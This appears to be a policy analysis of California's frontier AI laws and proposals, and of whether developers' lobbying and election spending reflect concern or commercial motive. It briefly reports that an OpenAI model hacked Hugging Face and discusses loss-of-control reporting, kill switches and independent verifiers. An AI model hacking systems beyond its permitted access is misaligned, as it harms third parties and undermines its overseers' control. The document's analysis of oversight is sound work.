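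Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach. He is probably right, because that bill's reporting duty did not depend on deception or injury. The incident still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the duty applied. If it did, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. The Attorney General could also have gone to court to demand better precautions.

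A report under SB 53 would have contained less information than OpenAI eventually published, because the form requires little more than a date and a short description. In the voluntary inquiry, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. An auditor with legal powers could have asked about the May irregularities and the adequacy of the safeguards and response.

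Arnold and Llerena proposed that developers report model theft and loss of control even if no one is hurt, and that an agency be able to refine the rules and investigate. To limit the burden, they suggested a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the developer had dealt with the problem. OpenAI's request in August for monitoring during training and evaluation addressed a different part of the gap. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so for now the gap exists in all three states.

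*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November by Scott Singer and colleagues, assessed SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. It argued that because governments do not yet know which AI rules work, the law lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives public bodies a way to check. It called the law a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It urged California to build up its capacity for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also expected early decisions about how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports, to shape the law for years.

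SB 53's first year was disappointing by the report's own measure. The year's most informative event became public because the victim announced it and the developers then chose to say more, not because of the law. The report's contributors are well placed to know how the law works, but several have since moved to organisations with an interest in it. Cuéllar joined Anthropic, one adviser now works at OpenAI, and one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

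### The return of audits and shutdown powers

In September 2026, Newsom signed two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which add part of what SB 53 left out, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813, under which the state approves independent auditors, gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that if someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A good audit could help the company show that it took care, and a bad one might help the victim. This is a modest version of Anthropic's 2024 idea that a company's precautions before a disaster should affect what it owes afterwards. But a company that expects a bad result can decline the audit.

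On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom went further. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for SB 813 auditors by 1 May 2027 and to complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027, 13 months before that law's own deadline for the register. It also asked the agency to advise by mid-November on four possible changes to state law:

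- Large frontier developers would have independent verifiers working inside their laboratories.
- Outsiders would verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to produce.
- Frontier models would have a "kill switch", which independent verifiers would test regularly.
- Developers would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kind seen that summer.

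Most of these ideas have a counterpart in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have required annual audits, a way to shut models down (a kill switch), and reports of dangerous incidents before anyone was hurt. Permanent verifiers in the laboratory would go further than the bill. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, a CalMatters story carried by Lost Coast Outpost (2026), called the order a "change of tune". That is fair on the kill switch and the urgency of the issue, but less clearly so on audits, because he had not objected to them in his veto message.

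The companies had also changed their positions. According to the same story, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would commit to outside monitoring. This was a larger concession than accepting SB 53, because a monitor can find things that a company would rather not publish. But a company that volunteers for monitoring can limit it, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood, and can change its mind.

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. As summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they are stricter than SB 1047 in several ways. The state would set mandatory baseline safety standards for every AI company, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. SB 1047 would have required developers to be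 able to shut their models down, but the Attorney General would have needed a court order to make them do so. The recommendations would also let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

None of these duties is law yet, and the legislature would have to pass them because an executive order cannot impose them on private companies. A new California law usually takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to make it urgent, so most of these duties would probably take effect in January 2028. Newsom had suggested a special session in September, and his term ends in January 2027.

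The summary proposes mandatory audits and a standard that companies do not write themselves, both of which SB 53 lacks. It proposes no new liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic called such liability the core of its proposal in 2024, and two years later neither the governor nor any of the five companies had made it a condition of supporting a stronger law.

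## Principle or commercial advantage: what the record can show

Few companies ask a government to regulate them, so when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI asked California a year later to make it stricter, critics looked for a commercial motive. They usually accuse the companies of rent-seeking, which means seeking rules that bring a firm profit by burdening its rivals rather than by serving customers better. Some call this regulatory capture. Strictly, capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, but in disputes about AI the term usually means that a company persuades a government to write rules its competitors cannot afford to follow, which is rent-seeking.

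Regulatory capture in the strict sense hardly applies to SB 53, because the law created no agency to oversee developers. Anthropic had also asked legislators in 2024 to drop SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division, the only new regulator it might have hoped to capture. But a company can engage in rent-seeking without an agency, by backing a law that imposes higher costs on others than on itself.

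### Four possible motives

A company might take a position on an AI bill because it fears a catastrophe, wants an advantage over its rivals, wants to look responsible, or wants to avoid expense. The table sets out what to expect from each motive.

| Motive | Expected behaviour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere concern** | Backs duties that cost it something, and changes its mind when the evidence of danger changes | Drops a duty it had called essential |
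| **Advantage over rivals** | Backs duties that cost rivals more than itself, and resists exemptions for small firms | Asks for lighter duties for everyone, or supports exemptions |
| **Reputation** | Supports rules when the public is watching and support is cheap, for instance after a bill has passed | Takes an unpopular position, or accepts a cost that nobody notices |
| **Avoiding cost** | Opposes expensive duties, accepts those that match its existing practice, and prefers one set of rules or none | Asks for expensive new duties |

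One company can have all of these motives at once, and they often predict the same act. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits all of them. A company worried about catastrophes would want the law, and so would one whose rivals had to do more to comply. The endorsement also made Anthropic look responsible and required little change because, by Amodei's account, the company already did what the bill required. The endorsement alone is therefore almost no evidence of why Anthropic gave it. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is similarly ambiguous, since either a wish to avoid costs or a sincere belief in open-weight models would explain it.

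### The best case for the advantage argument

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a detailed version of the argument in a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, before the last amendments to SB 1047. It argued that much of the cost of complying would be the same for a company of any size. A developer would need a safety protocol, annual reviews, an auditor and a certificate signed by an officer under penalty of perjury. Large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while start-ups would have to hire outside counsel. The firm expected the market to become more concentrated as a result, "to the benefit of big tech".

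Wiener had said the $100 million threshold protected start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models, that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, and that state officials could later change the definition of a covered model. It also argued that start-ups building on other companies' models might lose access to them if a court ordered a shutdown, and that the bill favoured closed models over open ones.

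The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) made a similar point four days later in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It wrote that compliance has an "outsized impact" on start-ups because they are small teams working on a single product.

The point about fixed costs is sound, and it applies to most regulation. The claim that SB 1047 would have reached ordinary start-ups is much weaker. The bill's test was the cost of the computing power used to train one model. NVCA counted more than 850 Californian AI start-ups that had raised $31 billion in 2024, or about $36 million each. The average start-up could not have trained one covered model even if it had spent everything it raised that year on computing power, and that money also had to pay for staff, data and many experiments. A few had raised far more, but those were hardly the small teams that NVCA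 described.

Andreessen Horowitz also misapplied one of the bill's numbers. To show that the threshold was close, it cited Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, which had all been trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. But that figure applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, and none of the three is a small firm. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million. Andreessen Horowitz also expected cheaper computing to bring more start-ups under the bill. More of them could then have reached 10^26 operations, but at a lower cost, and the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million.

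The complaint about open models was stronger, since OpenAI and Anthropic might have gained from the bill's heavier burden on open-weight developers. But the rival with the most to lose was Meta, also a large company. The argument about commercial advantage is therefore more convincing as a claim about closed versus open models than about large versus small companies.

Andreessen Horowitz concluded that SB 1047 would hand the market to the largest developers, but it undercut that conclusion in the same letter by telling Wiener that "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem" had concerns about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic thought only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Of the five companies' leaders, only Musk backed it outright. Perhaps Anthropic alone expected to gain, because it had written its safety policy first, but OpenAI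 and Google DeepMind had policies too. Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest, with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies.

### What a fixed cost would do

Suppose complying with SB 53 costs every large frontier developer $5 million a year, a figure invented to illustrate how a fixed cost works.

| Company | Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A company just above SB 53's threshold | $500 million | 1% |
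| A company 20 times larger | $10 billion | 0.05% |
| Anthropic, at its October 2025 rate | $7 billion | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, at its August 2026 rate | $65 billion | 0.008% |

As a share of revenue, the smaller company's burden is 20 times that of the $10 billion one, so critics are right about the direction of the effect. But a burden of 1 percent of revenue would be more an annoyance than a barrier, and it would matter only if some company were in that position. Google's and Meta's revenues are hundreds of times the threshold. xAI's own sales were far smaller in 2025, but the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and xAI had merged with the social network X that March.

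Anthropic was probably the company closest to SB 53's revenue threshold for a short time. The threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so its total for 2024 must have been well below that. By the time SB 53 took effect, the company was far above the threshold. For a developer growing this quickly, a fixed cost is a significant burden for only a matter of months.

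A well-funded laboratory with little to sell, by contrast, can train a frontier model and still fall below SB 53's revenue line, where it owes no framework and faces no fines. This gives the newcomer a small advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so the same laboratory would have had to comply in full. Even then, $5 million in compliance costs would have added at most 5 percent to a training run costing $100 million or more. A company able to raise $100 million could probably have raised the extra $5 million.

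### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the accusation famous on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration on many subjects.

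The claim about responsibility does not fit what happened in California. Wiener introduced SB 1047 five months before Anthropic's first letter on the bill, which withheld the company's support. Advocacy groups sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic helped SB 53 in its final days in the legislature, but most of the AI bills before state legislatures did not concern frontier safety.

A week later Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption and "proposed an early version of it". He added that damaging start-ups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

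The exemption is the better of Amodei's two answers, because a company trying to burden small rivals would have resisted it. But he overstated it, because smaller frontier developers still have the law's lighter duties. He also had more than one reason to favor the exemption. In September he had told KQED that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", citing both concern for competition and concern for reputation.

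His point about customers answers only part of the charge. Start-ups that build products on Claude pay Anthropic, but those that train their own frontier models compete with it, so Anthropic could want its customers to flourish while hoping these competitors fail. 404 Media thought the statement was "clearly designed to calm investors" worried about a quarrel with the White House. That is plausible, but the statement could still be true.

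Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 are better evidence, because it made them before Sacks's accusation. Most would have made the bill less demanding for every developer, and one would have allowed a higher computing threshold. A company trying to avoid costs would make such requests, while one trying to burden its rivals would want nearly the opposite.

Two other positions fit Sacks's theory better, though both also follow from a sincere fear of catastrophe. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it worried that the 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models. A lower threshold would cover more small developers, though only for the lighter duties. The liability rule Anthropic proposed in 2024 would have been hardest on companies that publish open-weight models. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without that rule. This counts against commercial advantage as a motive, because the rule would have hurt Meta,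 and against sincere concern, because Anthropic had called the rule the core of its proposal. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic preferred a modest law to none.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast and Amodei answered on X. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, since training and running the best models takes so much computation. He wanted rules that would allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

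Sacks warned that a federal AI agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues, and that models would wait for approval while China's did not. His concern about licensing was fair, since a delay of several months could hurt a small company with one model more than a large one with several. But it doesn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He argued that rules that slightly favour large chains can be worth having if they make the food safe. That seems right, so evidence that a rule gives incumbents some advantage is not enough to judge whether the rule is good.

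### The same test for OpenAI

OpenAI's record looks more contradictory. In his August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane warned about the cost of compliance: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later, OpenAI asked California to require more monitoring and security, which it said had taken "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies, but he thought they might also be necessary.

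The two positions are compatible if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers, as SB 53's framework does. The moat would then have to keep out Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which can all afford to monitor their models. It would also have to come mainly from fixed costs. Some of the costs Kimura listed are fixed, such as committees and internal policies, but the computing power needed to monitor a model presumably grows with the amount of training and testing, so a company that trains less would pay less.

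OpenAI had already paid for better monitoring, so it could still gain if its rivals had to pay for it too. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company that sincerely believed in the safeguards would also want its rivals to adopt them, because it would fear losing ground to a competitor that skipped them. The Next Web reported that a Google DeepMind employee described this fear to Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, asking whether xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily". Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it endorsed SB 53.

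Dixit suggested that OpenAI's motive was reputation, since it could tell the world that its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was harsher about the industry. He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

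OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, even though it could have used the bill against its rivals, above all Meta. This is strong evidence that commercial advantage was not its motive that year.

### What had changed just before each change of position

The timing of a company's change in position can narrow down its motive. The table sorts the main changes by what had just happened to the bill's text, its chance of passing, the outside world or the company's own business.

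| Change of position | What had just changed | Motives that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic writes favourably about SB 1047, August 2024 | **Text:** amendments met several of its requests | Concern, avoiding cost |
| Meta gives SB 53 qualified approval, 2025 | **Text:** no general duty to prevent harm from modified models | Avoiding cost, belief in open models |
| OpenAI stops opposing a California law outright and proposes a safe harbour, August 2025 | **Text and chance of passing:** Wiener's new bill was narrower, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state laws six weeks earlier | Avoiding cost |
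| Anthropic endorses SB 53, September 2025 | **Text and chance of passing:** audits had gone, and the final vote was five days away | All four |
| OpenAI welcomes SB 53, September 2025 | **Chance of passing:** Newsom had signed it | Reputation, avoiding cost |
| OpenAI backs stricter laws in other states and calls for audits, by July 2026 | **Chance of passing:** states were acting and Congress was not | Concern, avoiding the cost of conflicting rules |
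| OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53, August 2026 | **Events and business:** its models had hacked Hugging Face, and it was paying for new safeguards | Concern, reputation, advantage |
| OpenAI endorses four more bills, September 2026 | **Chance of passing and events:** all four had cleared the legislature, and OpenAI cited a jump in AI capabilities | Concern, reputation |

Anthropic and Meta changed their positions mainly when the legislative text changed. These changes are easy to explain, because both companies had said beforehand what they disliked. But they don't show whether principle or cost motivated the companies, since an amendment that makes a bill more sensible in a company's view usually also makes it cheaper to comply with.

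OpenAI changed its position more often, and mostly after the political situation had changed. A company gives up little by endorsing a bill that has already passed, and it gets good publicity, so reputation explains these endorsements well. OpenAI's request of August 2026 is different, because the law had been in force for months and nobody was making the company ask for more. The hack had given OpenAI new evidence of danger but had also embarrassed it publicly, so concern about the danger and concern for its reputation explain the timing equally well. A better test begins with the new legislative session on 7 December. If OpenAI drafts an amendment, finds a legislator to carry it and defends it against the trade associations when the hack is no longer news, reputation will be a much less convincing explanation.

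There is less evidence about Google's and xAI's motives. Google's opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with avoiding costs, but that alone is too little to rule out other motives. Musk's endorsement of the bill is consistent with both sincere concern and his feud with OpenAI, but not with avoiding costs. Avoiding costs better explains xAI's later lawsuit against the training-data law.

### Employees and lobbyists

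Some AI company employees took a different position on SB 1047 from their employers. On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in a personal capacity to support the bill. They said that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that companies could reasonably test for these risks and put safeguards in place.

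The employees' letter is better evidence of sincere concern than most of what the companies wrote. Employees often own shares in their company, so a law that damaged it would have cost them money, and those at OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their managers. The letter also counts against the idea that companies invented the danger to win favourable rules, since many of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill. But the signatories were a small, self-selected part of a very large workforce, and they could not commit their employers to anything.

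Companies' lobbying reports are less revealing. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, the most of 11 technology companies that together spent $20 million, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One (Fortune, 2026). *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that Meta also spent a record amount on lobbying in California in 2025, the year SB 53 passed. But these totals cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes social media and data centres, and companies do not have to report which side they took. The reports therefore don't show how much Meta spent on SB 53 or what it asked for.

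### Election spending

Election spending is more informative because the groups name the candidates they support and oppose. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

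| Donor or group | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with its affiliated super PACs | $80.8 million raised; $37.6 million spent for or against candidates | A single national framework overriding state laws, with light regulation |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million to Leading the Future | As above |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | $25 million to Leading the Future, of $50 million promised | As above |
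| Meta | $65 million to its own groups, of which they refunded $25 million | Support for state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | At least $20 million to Public First Action | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without an adequate replacement |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million to the Public First network | Stronger safeguards |

The totals for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's database of election filings. The group claims a higher total, saying by April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may be money raised by an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

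When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" (Fortune, 2025). Its largest target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law.

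This spending is in tension with OpenAI's claim to support state laws. By July 2026 the company had backed the RAISE Act, while a group its president had helped to fund was spending millions to keep one of the act's authors out of Congress. The Brockmans gave the money personally, and OpenAI did not direct it. But a president's donations matter more than an ordinary employee's, and a politician deciding whether to write a similar law would reasonably consider them along with the company's endorsement.

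Brockman and his wife initially promised $50 million to an AI super PAC, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. At the end of September he told staff that he had no plans to give the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction", as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal messages and attributed his decision to pressure from OpenAI staff. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, a complaint more about the results than the aim.

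Meta's spending is the most clearly connected to state law. When the company announced its first national super PAC, Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" (quoted in Quartz). Meta put $45 million into that group and $20 million into another for California. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that the two groups refunded $25 million over the summer of 2026, which Meta described only as "adjustments". The remaining $40 million is a large sum for a company that had called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation. The spending fits a motive of avoiding costs better than any other, though Meta may also sincerely think that state rules will harm the industry.

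Anthropic announced its $20 million gift in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation (WYSU, 2026). It had given nothing more by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links to a Reuters report dated 22 July about a $20 million donation, so the total may now be $40 million.

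Anthropic gave the money on the condition that Public First Action not use it to influence federal elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because the group also funds super PACs, and if Anthropic pays for its other campaigns, it can spend more of its remaining money on candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that one of these super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, had spent $18.5 million on races by 1 December, most of it from Public First groups. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it for this. Keeping its funders secret is hard to defend when the group campaigns for AI companies to disclose more.

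Citation Needed notes that critics think Anthropic is paying for policies that would help its business. That would be an odd way to help it, since the stricter state laws apply to Anthropic and exempt most of the start-ups that critics say it wants to suppress. The $20 million gift is better evidence of sincere concern than the endorsement of SB 53 was, because it cost money and made enemies among people close to the White House. But it is weaker evidence than it would be from a poorer company, since Anthropic, with revenue of $65 billion a year, takes in that much about every three hours.
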